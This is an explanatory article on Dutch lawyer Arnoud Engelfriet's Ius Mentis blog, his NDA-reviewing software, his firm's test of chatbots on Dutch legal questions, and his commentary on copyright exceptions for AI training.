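# Arnoud Engelfriet's Ius Mentis blog and its commentary on AI law

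## The blog, its question-and-answer format and its place in Dutch debate

Ius Mentis, Latin for "law of the mind", is the website of Arnoud Engelfriet, a Dutch lawyer who specialises in information technology. It combines explanatory articles on law and technology with a blog, "Internetrecht door Arnoud" ("internet law by Arnoud"), which he started in 2007. Many posts answer practical questions from readers. The blog covers internet law broadly, from copyright and software licences to domain names and hacking. In recent years it has also covered artificial intelligence and the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk.

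### The author and the site

Engelfriet came to internet law early, with a background in IT. He has worked in the field since 1993, according to his biography for the 2024 edition of WordCamp Nederland, a conference for users of the WordPress publishing software. He spent nine years at the electronics company Philips as a patent attorney and IP counsel, handling software, ICT contracts, joint development agreements and licences for patents and technology. In 2008 he moved to ICTRecht, a legal consultancy in Amsterdam. He also teaches part-time at the Vrije Universiteit.

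Engelfriet's title at ICTRecht has changed several times. He was an associate in October 2009, when he gave the talk *Legal aspects of the Open Web* (2009) at a conference of NLUUG, a Dutch association of Unix users. ICTRecht (2021) listed him as general director in the July issue of its quarterly magazine. The 2024 WordCamp programme listed him as General Director and Program Director, with final responsibility for ICTRecht Academy, the firm's training arm. By February 2025 he was Chief Knowledge Officer, the title given in Caspers, Engelfriet and colleagues (2025), *Kun je AI vertrouwen voor juridisch werk?*, the firm's study of legal advice from language models. The Dutch bookseller Wristers calls him a partner on its page for an October 2025 book, though he could be a partner while holding one of the other titles.

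Engelfriet's Ius Mentis site has standing articles, each explaining one subject and filed under a subject heading. There are more than 350 of them, in Dutch and English, according to *Ius Mentis*, an undated description of the site on piana.eu. The blog is quicker and more conversational, and Engelfriet uses it to point readers to the articles. In the autumn of 2007, for example, he announced a new article on modchips, which get around the copy protection in a game console. The article, filed under security and hacking, explains that people may in principle modify a device they have bought, but that distributing chips meant to defeat copy protection is a crime, as is possessing them for profit. The blog post summarized the article in two paragraphs, linked to it, and mentioned that it was a by-product of another he was writing about the iPhone.

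ICTRecht's company blog is separate from Engelfriet's. It has 158 posts filed under AI, 25 under the AI Act and four under AI agents, alongside older subjects such as European privacy law (41) and cookies (five). The firm publishes these posts under its own name, so only those Engelfriet signed can be attributed to him. He started his own blog before he joined the firm, while he was still at Philips, and signed one early post on patents "Arnoud (octrooigemachtigde)", which means patent attorney.

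### How a question becomes a post

A reader question (*lezersvraag* in Dutch) is a practical legal problem that a reader sends in and Engelfriet answers in public. The post starts with the reader's account of the facts. Engelfriet then picks the legal rule that decides the matter and applies it in plain language to reach an answer the reader can use. Other readers respond in the comments.

Engelfriet works in much the same way when a question comes from the news. An early example is "Diefstal van game-credits – kun je daar eigenaar van zijn?" ("Theft of game credits: can you own them?"), part of a run of posts from autumn 2007 headed by *Alweer eerste rechtszaak over GPL* ("Yet another first lawsuit over the GPL").

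Few facts were available. There had been attempts to take somebody's credits in the online game RuneScape, a secondary-school pupil had been hit, and the journalist Arjan Dasselaar had complained in a column about the sensational coverage. Engelfriet set the violence aside, since assault and threats are crimes whatever the motive, and asked whether tricking somebody out of their credits is a crime.

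Engelfriet started from the rules of the game. Whatever they permit is allowed in principle, so a player who spends weeks earning an expensive suit of armour and loses it when another player kills his character has no grounds for complaint. If the other player cheated by using a bot, a program that plays automatically, the victim should ask the game's operators to undo the result. A court will sometimes award damages as well. He compared this to a footballer who breaks a leg in a brutal tackle and recovers his hospital costs.

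Players were buying and selling game objects for real money on various websites, on a scale that had led Korea to tax the trade. A buyer who loses an expensive purchase soon begins to talk about property and theft. Engelfriet explained that under the Dutch Civil Code a person can own a *zaak*, a "thing", which he described as an object that people can control. Abstract things fall outside this definition. Copyright or a patent may protect some of them, but a patent holder does not own the invention and can only forbid others to exploit it commercially.

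On a physicist's view, a sword in a computer game might be enough like a table or a car to count as a thing, because it consists of electric currents or magnetic fields in a computer, which are unique and controllable. But the drafters of the Code refused to equate things with matter in the scientific sense, and let the needs of "practical legal life" decide what the law treats as a thing. Engelfriet concluded that if enough people believe they own their furniture in the online world Habbo, or their rare equipment in World of Warcraft, then they do. He added that players who design their own objects, as in Second Life, can probably claim copyright in them, but that players who only use the standard objects cannot, because the game's designer made those.

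From this short post, a player who has lost something learns to ask whether the rules of the game allowed it, whether the operator can reverse it, whether money changed hands and who designed the object. Readers don't need legal training to follow it. The patent post is also concise. In it, Engelfriet corrected a magazine article that had described a patent as the exclusive right to produce an invention. He wrote that a patent is only a permit to litigate. Somebody who invents a better way to make a medicine can patent the improvement and still need permission from whoever holds the patent on the medicine itself.

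The post on game credits is flawed as legal analysis, though. Engelfriet's quotation of Article 3:2 of the Civil Code left out the requirement that a thing be *tangible*, even though the next part of his argument depends on that word. He also used civil law to answer a criminal-law question. The Dutch Criminal Code defines theft as taking a "good", and the criminal courts read that word more widely than civil lawyers read "thing". The post does not mention the Supreme Court's 1921 ruling that electricity could be stolen, which is one of the best-known judgments in Dutch criminal law and an obvious precedent for a post about currents in a computer. The needs of legal practice are also not the same as the results of a poll of players.

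The post's conclusion was still right, though its reasoning was somewhat wrong. In January 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in a case where two boys had forced another to hand over a virtual amulet and mask in RuneScape, and it accepted that such objects can be stolen.

Some of these weaknesses come from the question-and-answer format. Someone who sends in a question tells one side of the story, and the answer is only as reliable as that account. By contrast, Engelfriet could check the record himself for his post on the GPL, a free-software licence that obliges anyone who distributes a program to supply its source code. The developers of BusyBox, a free software program, had sued Monsoon Multimedia for using it in digital video recorders without supplying the source code. The news site Tweakers had repeated a press release calling this the first such lawsuit in American history.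 Engelfriet pointed to an earlier one, between MySQL and Progress, which the parties had settled.

He then reconstructed the dispute from messages on Monsoon's own support forum. In March a user asked whether the company's boxes ran Linux. On 5 September an employee confirmed that they did and said the company should publish the parts of the code it had modified. Engelfriet noted that this was wrong, since the licence covers all the GPL code, not just the changes. But the next day Monsoon promised to release the complete BusyBox source. About two weeks later the BusyBox authors sued, quoting the employee's forum message against the company. Engelfriet found this improper. Dutch lawyers call it *rauwelijks dagvaarden*, suing without fair warning, and he expected it to discourage companies from talking openly about their use of free software. He could make that judgment because he had read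 both sides' statements, which is seldom possible when answering a letter from one reader.

Answers of a few paragraphs leave little room for case law, and Engelfriet quotes rulings mainly when they are news, rather than to support each proposition as a textbook would. Another post of that autumn deals with a man who had registered the domain name "Netschaap", a pun on the browser Netscape and the Dutch word for sheep. A court had found in 2003 that he was using the trademark commercially, because he offered e-mail forwarding through his domain names. The appeal court found no infringement, because he did not offer the e-mail services under the name "Netschaap". The post quotes the court's separate finding that nobody had shown that the name harmed Netscape's reputation or that the domain holder drew any unfair advantage from that reputation.

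Nobody reviews a post before it goes up, and corrections come afterwards. In 2007 Engelfriet admitted that he had earlier given an unqualified yes to the question of whether people may unlock an iPhone, and he returned to the question in a series for the website of the magazine Macwereld. In the BusyBox post, he changed his prediction of a settlement once the parties had settled, and added a dated update. This practice is honest, but it is slower and less certain than review by another lawyer, since a reader may act on the first version and never see the correction.

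The comments can supply facts that a post lacks. 24oranges (2011), an English-language blog, covered a Dutch ruling about a recruitment business that had used the Twitter account @mediavacatures to follow a competitor's customers. The court did not consider following them unlawful in itself and objected only to confusing the public. For more on the dispute, 24oranges turned to a comment on Engelfriet's blog from someone who claimed to work for one of the companies involved. A comment section can attract people with inside knowledge, but other readers cannot easily check who they are.

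### Readers, republication and citations

The WordCamp biography describes the site as one of the most popular Dutch websites on ICT and law, and the Wristers page describes it as one of the most extensive. These flattering descriptions come from texts meant to introduce Engelfriet to an audience, and neither text gives visitor numbers. How other people have used his work is better evidence of the site's reach.

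Engelfriet has also written outside the blog. In the autumn of 2007, the writer Björn Wijers built on his essay "Van kopijrecht naar auteursrecht" in a piece for an opinion weblog. Wijers argued that existing copyright law does not fit twenty-first-century creativity. Engelfriet has also written for The Next Web, an English-language technology site, and Wristers lists him as a contributor to the *Tijdschrift voor Internetrecht*, a Dutch journal of internet law.

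In June 2014 Engelfriet took part in a copyright debate at IE-Forum, a Dutch website for intellectual-property lawyers. In *Een downloadverbod is zinloos, want het is niet te handhaven* (Engelfriet, 2014), he argued that a ban on downloading is pointless because it cannot be enforced. He opened with his student days, when everyone cycled without lights and turned right on red. Pedestrians, he joked, would just have to look out, or else develop a new business model, "pardon", a pair of glasses. As on his blog, he used a homely comparison and made fun of a familiar argument, here for an audience of specialists.

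Engelfriet's professional standing is clearest in copyright scholarship. *Werkt de mijnwerk opt-out voor mijn werk?* (Engelfriet and Visser, 2024), a seven-page article in the journal *Auteursrecht*, examined whether rightholders can effectively keep their works out of AI training. Dirk Visser is professor of intellectual property law at Leiden and a practising attorney in Amsterdam. He thanked Engelfriet in the first footnote of *AI en auteursrecht* (Visser, 2025), an overview of how far the law had answered the main copyright questions about AI. The footnote also names Martin Senftleben, a copyright professor at the University of Amsterdam, among others.

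All this shows that specialists in the field know Engelfriet, write with him and consult him, but it is weaker evidence of the blog's role in the debate. A professor may thank him for comments on a draft without ever having used the blog, and he would have had the expertise to co-author papers without blogging. Some of the discussion also takes place elsewhere. In *De verboden metafoor*, Smit cites a LinkedIn post by Engelfriet from 27 June 2025 when discussing which words people should use for what AI systems do with texts. None of these sources shows an effect on legislation, court judgments or government policy.

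### The commercial interest

Engelfriet comments on rules from which his firm, ICTRecht, earns money. The firm advertises AI advice, AI products and courses on the same website as its company blog, and he has been responsible for the Academy that gives the courses. Under the AI Act, staff who work with AI should have *AI literacy*, a working knowledge of it, which is a reason to buy training. He has also had interests in legal software, as co-founder of the JuriBlox legal suite and builder of NDA Lynn, a program that reads confidentiality agreements.

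*The Annotated AI Act*, a 450-page article-by-article commentary, came out in October 2025 at €99. Its publisher is "Ius Mentis (ICTRecht)", so a commercial product carries the names of both the free website and the firm.

A firm that sells compliance work gains when businesses believe their duties are heavy or hard to understand without help. That gives Engelfriet a reason to find a duty where the text leaves room for doubt. Readers should keep this in mind when an answer ends in advice to draw up a policy or train the staff, though it does not prove that he has slanted any particular answer. His practice also makes his answers concrete, because he sees contracts and disputes that a commentator without clients would know less about. The connection is public, since the imprint carries both names and his biographies name the firm. A disclosure beside the answer itself would help most, like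 the one he gave in 2007 when he signed his post on patents as a patent attorney.

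## How the coverage moved toward AI

Engelfriet was building legal AI by 2017, five years before ChatGPT made the subject popular with lawyers. His later software, talks and books show roughly when he took up each new AI question, but not how many of his blog posts dealt with AI. He may have raised some of these questions earlier on the blog.

### NDA Lynn, the "lawyerbot"

Companies sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before they share confidential information, such as a prototype or a customer list. In *Getting the NDA out of the Way with Machine Learning*, Engelfriet (2018) argued that businesspeople wrongly treat these contracts as standard. The wording varies, so somebody should read each one before signing. But a lawyer's review is expensive, and lawyers find the work boring, since they mostly look for departures from stock phrases. He thought a machine could do this. He wrote the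 article for the blog of BigML, whose machine-learning service he had used. In it, he invited companies to make their own "NDA-reading lawyerbot" with his program, NDA Lynn.

A user uploaded an NDA in English and said whether they would be giving information, getting it, or both. The program, Lynn, extracted the text, and a machine-learning model sorted each sentence into one of twenty-odd legal categories, such as the purpose of the agreement, the duration of the secrecy or the security required of the recipient. Lynn then treated all the sentences in a category as a single clause, and a separate model for each category classified the clause by "flavor". A security clause, for example, could be strict, relaxed or intermediate.

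The last step used no machine learning. Lynn looked up the verdict in a table, using the flavor and the user's answer. For example, a relaxed security clause is bad for somebody giving information, because the information could end up in the wrong hands without the recipient breaking the contract. The design was sensible because a lawyer who disagreed with a verdict could change the table without changing the models. Companies that bought the Business Edition could make such changes.

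Users got a report on each clause. For *This AI checks NDAs for free* (2018), a reporter at The Next Web tried Lynn on a few NDAs from colleagues. It flagged "dealbreakers" in most of them, though Engelfriet admitted that such clauses aren't necessarily a problem. About 2,000 people had used the program by then, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Dutch AI Start-Up, NDA Lynn, Seeks To Crack Everyday Doc Review* (2018). The check was free for users who let Lynn learn from their document, as 90% did, and cost €45 otherwise. Engelfriet would review the NDA himself for €99.

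The reported accuracy varies. On 21 February 2018 Artificial Lawyer reported 87.21% accuracy in identifying clauses and a recall of 82.85%, so Lynn found about 83 of every 100 clauses it should have found. Six days later The Next Web reported 94.8%, without explaining what the tests measured. In April Engelfriet reported 94% for sorting sentences and an average of "well over 90%" for the flavor models. His training data had grown from 300 NDAs to more than 1,200, which may account for some of the improvement, but a gain of seven points in six days looks more like the result of a different test. The Next Web also compared its figure with an average of 85% for human lawyers, but that number came from a study by a competitor, LawGeex, so the comparison means little.

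The NDAs in Engelfriet's collection had 30 to 60 sentences each. At 94% accuracy, Lynn would put about two to four of them in the wrong category. This may be harmless, or a misplaced sentence may contain the one odd obligation the user needed to know about. These percentages don't measure how often Lynn approved a bad NDA, which is what a user would most want to know. Engelfriet told Artificial Lawyer that Lynn had never approved a clearly unusual clause, but he was talking about his own product, and people most need a lawyer for borderline clauses.

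Engelfriet had labelled the first 300 NDAs, about 10,000 sentences, by hand, so Lynn learned his preferences along with the law. For instance, he disliked NDAs that last forever, which some companies don't mind. He told The Next Web that Lynn also kept labelling NDAs under California law as too strict, even when they were quite permissive, because a disproportionate number of the strict NDAs in his archive came from California.

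The program later appeared under the name Lynn Legal. An undated directory entry, Legaltech Hub's *Lynn Legal by JuriBlox*, lists a free NDA review and a referral to a human lawyer if the automated review is inconclusive.

### The draft AI Act and ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That July, ICTRecht's magazine explained the proposal in an article about the prospects for autonomous drones. The article shows the firm's interest in the AI Act but is not evidence of Engelfriet's own views. It said that riskier systems would face stricter rules, and that almost all of the draft concerned high-risk systems. Drones were not on the high-risk list, but the firm expected them to be added because it believed that self-driving cars already counted as high-risk. Drone makers would then have to document the risks and register their systems in a European database, which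 the firm worried would hold back innovation.

The article overlooked a separate annex of the draft, in which the Commission dealt with both drones and cars and left most of the requirements for them to aviation and vehicle law. A drone maker who relied on the article could have prepared for the wrong rules.

Lawyers had little use for AI until ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, according to Caspers and colleagues. The following year, Engelfriet gave a keynote on generative AI to NLUUG, the association of Unix users where he had discussed the open web in 2009. In *Open Minds, Open Source*, he asked whether a bot can create art in the style of a human artist without infringing copyright. He also asked whether people may download the entire internet for machine learning, and what happens when AI systems conceive inventions and seek patents.

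NDA Lynn had been about AI in lawyers' own work, and the draft AI Act was largely about product safety. Generative AI brought Engelfriet back to intellectual property, which he had practised at Philips. The subject also suited the open-source developers in his audience, who had argued for decades about who may copy what. AI companies were now training models on their code.

His biography for the keynote mentions that he was writing two books on the AI Act. The EU did not adopt the Act until 2024, so its text could still change while he was writing. That year, he and Dirk Visser also published their article on whether rightholders can keep their works out of AI training.

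### Testing language models on Dutch law

In February 2025 Engelfriet returned to software that does legal work. He and eight others at ICTRecht signed *Kun je AI vertrouwen voor juridisch werk?* ("Can you trust AI for legal work?"), a test of language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Caspers and colleagues wrote 75 questions across five fields of law and three levels of difficulty. An easy question asked which rights people have under European privacy law, while a hard one asked for a liability clause for a supplier of online software.

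The team put the questions to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The paid models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked the free versions each question twice in December 2024 and the paid versions once in January 2025, and collected about 900 answers. They typed plain questions into the chat window, with no special instructions or follow-ups, because they expected a busy lawyer to do the same.

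Experienced lawyers graded the answers for accuracy, relevance and completeness. For accuracy, they gave a point for each correct fact or reference that the question called for, deducted a point for each wrong one, and gave zero for omissions. They scored relevance and completeness separately, each from one to ten.

Caspers and colleagues illustrated this with a question about an employer who wants to dismiss a sick employee on the spot for doing freelance work. The AI answer listed plausible factors and cited the right article of the Civil Code, but it invented a judgment of the Amsterdam appeal court. Worse, it missed the ban on dismissal during illness, which was the point of the question. It still scored one point for accuracy, because it earned two for the article and the factors and lost one for the invented judgment. The omission lowered only the other two marks, to six for relevance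 and four for completeness. This is a weakness in the scoring, because the headline rankings use only accuracy.

The table gives the average accuracy out of ten, with the free version first and the paid version second.

| System | Privacy | Contracts | Intellectual property | Employment | Company law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.4 / 8.1 | 4.2 / 7.1 | 5.4 / 8.0 | 6.1 / 7.6 | 5.6 / 8.2 |
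| Claude | 6.4 / 9.3 | 5.0 / 6.6 | 7.7 / 8.2 | 5.3 / 6.5 | 6.9 / 8.8 |
| Copilot | 4.4 / 8.7 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 4.7 / 8.1 | 3.4 / 3.5 | 5.3 / 5.9 |
| Gemini | 6.5 / 6.8 | 4.3 / 7.3 | 5.1 / 7.2 | 4.4 / 7.0 | 5.8 / 6.1 |

The paid version did better in all twenty comparisons, often by a lot. The other conclusions are less certain. Caspers and colleagues named the paid version of Claude the winner, but it averaged 7.9 over the five fields and ChatGPT averaged 7.8, and each answered each question only once. They also called ChatGPT the best at contracts, although Gemini scored higher in their own table.

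They concluded that AI handles European law better than Dutch law, and suspected that the models had been trained on more text about fields the EU has harmonised, such as privacy. The weak marks for employment law fit this explanation. Company law doesn't fit it well, because ChatGPT got its best mark there and Claude its second best, even though the field is largely national.

A more surprising conclusion, that the models did better on complex questions than on simple ones, rests on a very small difference. Averaged over the four paid systems, the hard questions scored 7.3 and the easy ones 7.2. Without intellectual property, the easy questions scored higher, at 7.6 to about 6.9. According to the paper, the harder intellectual property questions left more room for general explanation, which earned points.

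The descriptions of errors are more useful than the rankings. ChatGPT and Claude often cited a real case with the wrong case number. In intellectual property, ChatGPT repeatedly made up judgments, while Copilot relied on the American doctrine of fair use even when the question was explicitly about European rules. Several systems confused terminating a contract with annulling it. Only annulment treats the contract as if it had never existed, so a client given the wrong answer could be badly mistaken about what the other side still owes. Copilot also presented any legal website as being as authoritative as the Supreme Court. When asked which parts of a program copyright protects, it cited a post on the company blog of ICTRecht, the firm that was grading the answers.

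Caspers and colleagues advised lawyers to use AI for a first look at a problem and to check that every source exists. They almost called it professional negligence to use the free versions on real cases, but wrote elsewhere that good checking can make even free tools useful. The last page of the study introduces the AI advisers, including Engelfriet, whose services ICTRecht sells. The invented judgments are still a good reason for checking, and the firm put the questions and the models' answers online, where other lawyers can judge the grading.

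The study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether a mark of seven is better or worse than a junior lawyer would get. It also doesn't report how many people graded each answer, or whether they knew which system had produced it. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so the marks are no guide to what lawyers can use now. The announced follow-up was about the four providers' compliance with privacy law, not a second round of legal questions.

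Their warning against blind trust has held up better. *Casus arbeidsrecht*, a 2026 blog post from HAN, a Dutch university of applied sciences, gives the same warning in almost the same words and also considers people with no legal training, who are less able to spot a mistake. The post describes a small study in which ten people had to draft a legal petition with ChatGPT.

### From mid-2025 to 2026

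Engelfriet's LinkedIn post of 27 June 2025, which Smit cites, carried tags for AI, text and data mining (the automated analysis of works) and "internetrecht" (internet law), so he was still presenting AI as part of that field.

His English-language book *The Annotated AI Act*, published in October 2025, comments on all 113 articles of the Act. It also connects them to the EU's wider system of product legislation and points out questions that the Act leaves open, with 168 references to the literature, according to Wristers. The bookseller describes it as a thoroughly updated edition, so an earlier version was probably one of the two books he was working on in 2023. On the blog he can choose questions that interest him or his readers, but in the book he had to explain every article.

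The newest dated AI posts are on ICTRecht's company blog, and Engelfriet may have had no part in them. On 4 June 2026 ICTRecht published a post on AI and the new Dutch Archives Act, about who guards a government's records once it uses AI. The next day it published one on using customer-service chatbots responsibly. Around March 2026, ICTRecht's topic index, *Blogs about*, listed 146 posts from over the years under AI and 634 under data and privacy. The AI total has since reached 158.

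## The AI questions that recur and the answers given

Engelfriet has repeatedly addressed whether a developer may train an AI model on other people's published work without asking them. He raised the question in his 2023 keynote, answered it with Dirk Visser in their 2024 journal article, and returned to part of it on LinkedIn in June 2025. In the article, they answer yes, on two conditions that are harder to apply than they sound: the developer must have lawful access to the work, and the rightholder must not have reserved the right.

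### Whether training needs permission

The answer rests on the text and data mining exception, a 2019 EU copyright rule that covers automated searches for patterns, trends and connections. The European Commission's 2016 proposal covered only non-commercial research organisations and heritage institutions. Commercial mining was added later, presumably because legislators feared that a ban would scare off investment, as Engelfriet and Visser suggest. The Dutch version, Article 15o of the Copyright Act, lets anyone copy a work for mining, for profit or not, if they meet the two conditions.

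It isn't obvious that training a chatbot counts as mining. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in the 2023–2024 session that the definition of mining is broad and seems to cover training AI on news texts. Engelfriet and Visser start from the same premise. In March 2025 a court in Budapest asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training counts as mining, and whether it involves copying in the legal sense at all. The questions arose in a Hungarian news publisher's case against Google over its chatbot Gemini.

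Engelfriet and Visser had raised that doubt too. A miner wants facts and statistical patterns, and nobody reads the copies. The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben examined the treaty conferences of 1967 and 1996 and concluded that the states had not meant copyright to cover copies that aren't made for people to perceive. If he is right, developers don't need an exception. Engelfriet and Visser discuss the argument but don't rely on it, because EU law defines copying very broadly and most of the debate is now about the exceptions.

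An older exception, for temporary copies, is a poor fit for AI training. The Court of Justice accepted it for Infopaq, a company that scanned newspaper articles, searched them automatically for certain words and then deleted the scans. But AI developers have reason to keep their training data for years, to retrain their models.

Rightholders can also invoke the *three-step test*, under which every copyright exception may apply only in special cases, may not interfere with the normal exploitation of a work, and may not unreasonably harm the rightholder's legitimate interests. Publishers can argue that training on their work without payment fails the test, since they could have sold the data and the resulting AI competes with them. Engelfriet and Visser thought this went rather far, because a rightholder has to lose a real source of income and the theoretical possibility of charging is not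 enough.

That argument was stronger in early 2024 than it is now. Visser (2025), in *AI en auteursrecht medio 2025*, pointed to a list of publishers that have licensed their work to AI companies, including Reuters, the *Financial Times* and *Le Monde*. In July 2025 the Dutch news publishers made a deal with TNO, the research organisation that is developing the Dutch language model GPT-NL. Now that developers pay for such licences, a developer who trains on a publisher's work without paying may be depriving the publisher of a sale. Still, the two European courts in Hamburg and Amsterdam that had considered the test by then found no conflict with it.

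### "Excel on steroids"

On 27 June 2025 Engelfriet asked his LinkedIn followers to stop talking about computers as if they were people. He wrote that AI doesn't learn, understand or think, and called it "Excel on steroids". He said that talk of learning ruins the legal debate because lawyers build positions on the metaphor, when they should start with what the system actually does. He also argued that training differs from older kinds of deliberate copying, which were meant to take some of the maker's market.

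Smit, a doctoral researcher in intellectual property at Leiden, suspects that an American ruling had provoked him. Four days earlier, Judge Alsup in Northern California had held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and had compared it to children learning. Fair use is the American exception under which a judge weighs, among other things, the purpose of a use and its effect on the market for the original. Alsup thought that copyright does not protect authors against competition from AI. Two days after his ruling, Judge Chhabria of the same court held in a case against Meta that it does, but that the authors had failed to prove such harm. Engelfriet's remark about market share puts him nearer to Alsup than to Chhabria on this point, though he dislikes Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren.

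Smit agrees that a legal analysis can't be based on a metaphor, but he doubts that lawyers can find a vocabulary free of human associations. He argues that the word "train" also applies to people, and that *genereren* (to generate), the approved word for what AI does, means the same as *scheppen* (to create).

His more serious point is about memorisation. When he typed only the name "Hergé" into Sora, OpenAI's generator, he got pictures of Tintin. He concludes that the model contains a copy of the character, even if nobody can point to it among the *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, just as a vinyl record contains music that nobody can hear without a player. Smit thinks the comparison with a human learner fails here, because the public can't download works from a person's brain.

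Smit has shown the limits of Engelfriet's post but has not refuted it, since the post did not deal with memorisation. A model can return Tintin on request, which a spreadsheet can do only if somebody has put Tintin in it. This example also conflicts with the idea that training extracts only statistical information. Smit is also right that a lack of intent is no defence to infringement. Visser takes a view close to Smit's, that if a work comes out of a model, the model contains it.

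A Munich court agreed in November 2025, in a case that the German music-rights organisation GEMA brought against OpenAI. It held that song lyrics the model had memorised were copies and that the mining exception did not cover them. On that reasoning, a developer can meet both conditions of the exception and still infringe if the model memorises too much.

### Lawful access

A work that anyone can open online, without terms of use, will usually meet the first condition. But much of what is freely available online is there illegally. Engelfriet and Visser mention Sci-Hub, which offers scientific articles from behind publishers' paywalls. A developer's crawler, the program that collects web pages, cannot easily distinguish such a copy from a legitimate one.

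Engelfriet and Visser looked to the 2016 *GS Media* ruling to consider how much checking the law can expect. In that case, the Court of Justice decided that a commercial party that posts a hyperlink has to investigate whether the linked material is legal. If the courts extended this to mining, a commercial developer would have to prove that its sources were offering the work lawfully, which would be close to impossible for one that has downloaded a large part of the internet.

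Companies that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise much less. They agree not to crawl websites that courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale, and an EU website will link to lists of these sites. But the code is voluntary and doesn't change the exception, so a company could keep its promise and still lose in court over pirated books from a site that isn't listed.

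American developers have learned that pirated sources can be expensive. Judge Alsup's approval of training did not cover illegal copies of books, and Anthropic settled at the end of August 2025 while facing a claim for billions. Meta had trained on LibGen, a collection of millions of pirated books, with Mark Zuckerberg's approval. In Europe, neither the Hamburg nor the Amsterdam case was decided on lawful access.

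Paid access raises a different problem, because the contract may forbid mining. Engelfriet and Visser give the example of Getty Images' American lawsuit against the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They say the makers had taken Getty's cheapest subscription, while only the most expensive one allowed mining. In its complaint, Getty instead described copying from its websites without any licence, but whether a contract forbids mining is still a good question to ask.

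They find it quite defensible that one business can bind another to such a term. They also find it defensible that only a machine-readable reservation counts for works online, in which case the ban in the contract would have no effect. They don't choose between the two positions, so a subscriber who wants to avoid a lawsuit is safer obeying the contract.

### How to reserve the right

Rightholders who do not reserve their rights in effect permit text and data mining of their work. According to KVAN's *Kennisdocument Tekst- en Datamining in de Auteurswet* (2026), guidance for Dutch archives, many heritage institutions still have no explicit policy, so commercial parties may in principle mine their digital collections. Engelfriet and Visser saw no reason for rightholders to hesitate to make a reservation. Under Article 15o, rightholders must do so expressly and "in an appropriate manner", such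 as by machine-readable means if the work is online.

Reserving rights is easy elsewhere in Dutch copyright law, where a newspaper can stop other media from reusing its news reports with one line in the colophon. Engelfriet and Visser inferred from the stricter wording of Article 15o that such a line is not enough against text and data miners, though they admitted that the EU directive is decisive. The directive doesn't help much. According to its preamble, a reservation for online works is appropriate only if it is machine-readable, but a website's terms and conditions, which are written for human readers, can apparently qualify.

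The best-known machine-readable tool is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. It dates from the early days of search engines, and Engelfriet and Visser thought it of little use here. If the owner excludes crawlers by name, new crawlers aren't covered. Excluding all crawlers also removes the site from Google and Bing. In 2023 Google introduced a separate setting that lets owners keep their sites in its search results but out of certain AI products. The setting doesn't affect other companies' crawlers.

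*Die Zeit*, *Le Monde* and *The Guardian* tried to get round this by writing a reservation into robots.txt in ordinary sentences. They put it on lines that begin with #, which marks comments that programs skip. Engelfriet and Visser doubted that the reservation would succeed in court, because comments are not meant for machines to read.

Engelfriet and Visser held that a text is machine-readable when people have agreed beforehand what its symbols mean, so that a program can recognise and follow them without guessing. They therefore resisted the argument that every notice is now machine-readable because a language model can read a comment or any other sentence. Websites forbid mining in all sorts of words and seldom define them. Today's models will interpret a plainly worded ban correctly, though, and the remaining difficult cases are notices so vague that lawyers would disagree about them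 too.

An agreed standard would settle the matter, but earlier attempts had little success. In the late 2000s publishers introduced a more precise alternative to robots.txt, and almost nobody adopted it. In 2022 a group at the web standards body W3C proposed a protocol for mining reservations. Some European publishers adopted it, but no mining company joined the discussion. Labels on individual works can also get lost. Artists on the image site DeviantArt can tag a picture as off limits to AI, but the tag doesn't carry over when somebody downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere.

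Engelfriet and Visser drew their best argument from this history. If a reservation is valid only when it follows a standard that miners have accepted, miners can defeat all reservations by accepting no standard. Legislators who gave rightholders an opt-out can hardly have wanted that. But they also saw why a miner might prefer to stay "blind". If every publisher makes a reservation, the exception has no effect, and start-ups that can't afford licences suffer most. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had already said they would respect robots.txt, perhaps because they already had their data and could afford to buy more.

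Engelfriet and Visser wanted a standard quickly, from the Commission if the market didn't produce one. They predicted that the courts would otherwise contradict each other, which happened within a year. In September 2024 the Hamburg court ruled on a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets for training image models. It accepted a reservation written in ordinary language in a photo site's colophon, reasoning that machines can read whatever people can. Five weeks later the Amsterdam court decided a case between two news publishers and HowardsHome, a media-monitoring service. It accepted only a robots.txt entry directed at the specific company. A publisher would then have to know in advance who will mine its site, which is the defect Engelfriet and Visser had pointed out.

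Neither ruling settles much. LAION won anyway, because the court treated its work as scientific research, which rightholders can't opt out of. The Amsterdam case was not about training AI. In December 2025 the appeal court in Hamburg also ruled for LAION, but it rejected the notice in ordinary language because the photographer had not shown that software could process it in 2021, when LAION collected its data. By that reasoning, the same notice might well be enough against a company that crawls the site today.

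The Code of Practice comes closest to the guidance that Engelfriet and Visser had asked for. Companies that sign it promise to obey robots.txt, despite its faults. They also promise to follow other machine-readable protocols that a standards organisation has adopted, or that rightholders use widely and the parties have generally agreed on in talks. AI companies take part in those talks, so they have some say in which reservations count outside the formal standards.

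Senftleben and others prefer a levy, under which AI companies could train on whatever they liked and pay into a fund for human creators. Engelfriet and Visser left this aside. Visser returned to it in 2025, asking who should pay, how to calculate the amount and who should get the money. Music has collecting societies that could handle it, but most other kinds of work don't.

### The AI Act and its new dates

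Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations. While the Act was still a draft, Engelfriet and Visser thought this duty might prove decisive. By the summer of 2025, Visser had lost much of that hope. He wrote that the opt-out was too unclear, that the compulsory summary of training data was a superficial form, and that the big AI companies, mostly based outside the EU, took little notice. His judgment came early, though, because the Commission could not fine these providers until August 2026.

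Engelfriet's comparison with Excel would be a poor guide to what the Act covers, because an ordinary spreadsheet applies formulas that somebody has typed in and so falls outside the Act. *De AI act*, a factsheet from the firm ICTRecht, defines an algorithm as any fixed set of instructions and says it becomes AI when it derives rules itself. This test is a useful first check but slightly too narrow, because the Act can also cover systems that draw inferences from knowledge that people have encoded.

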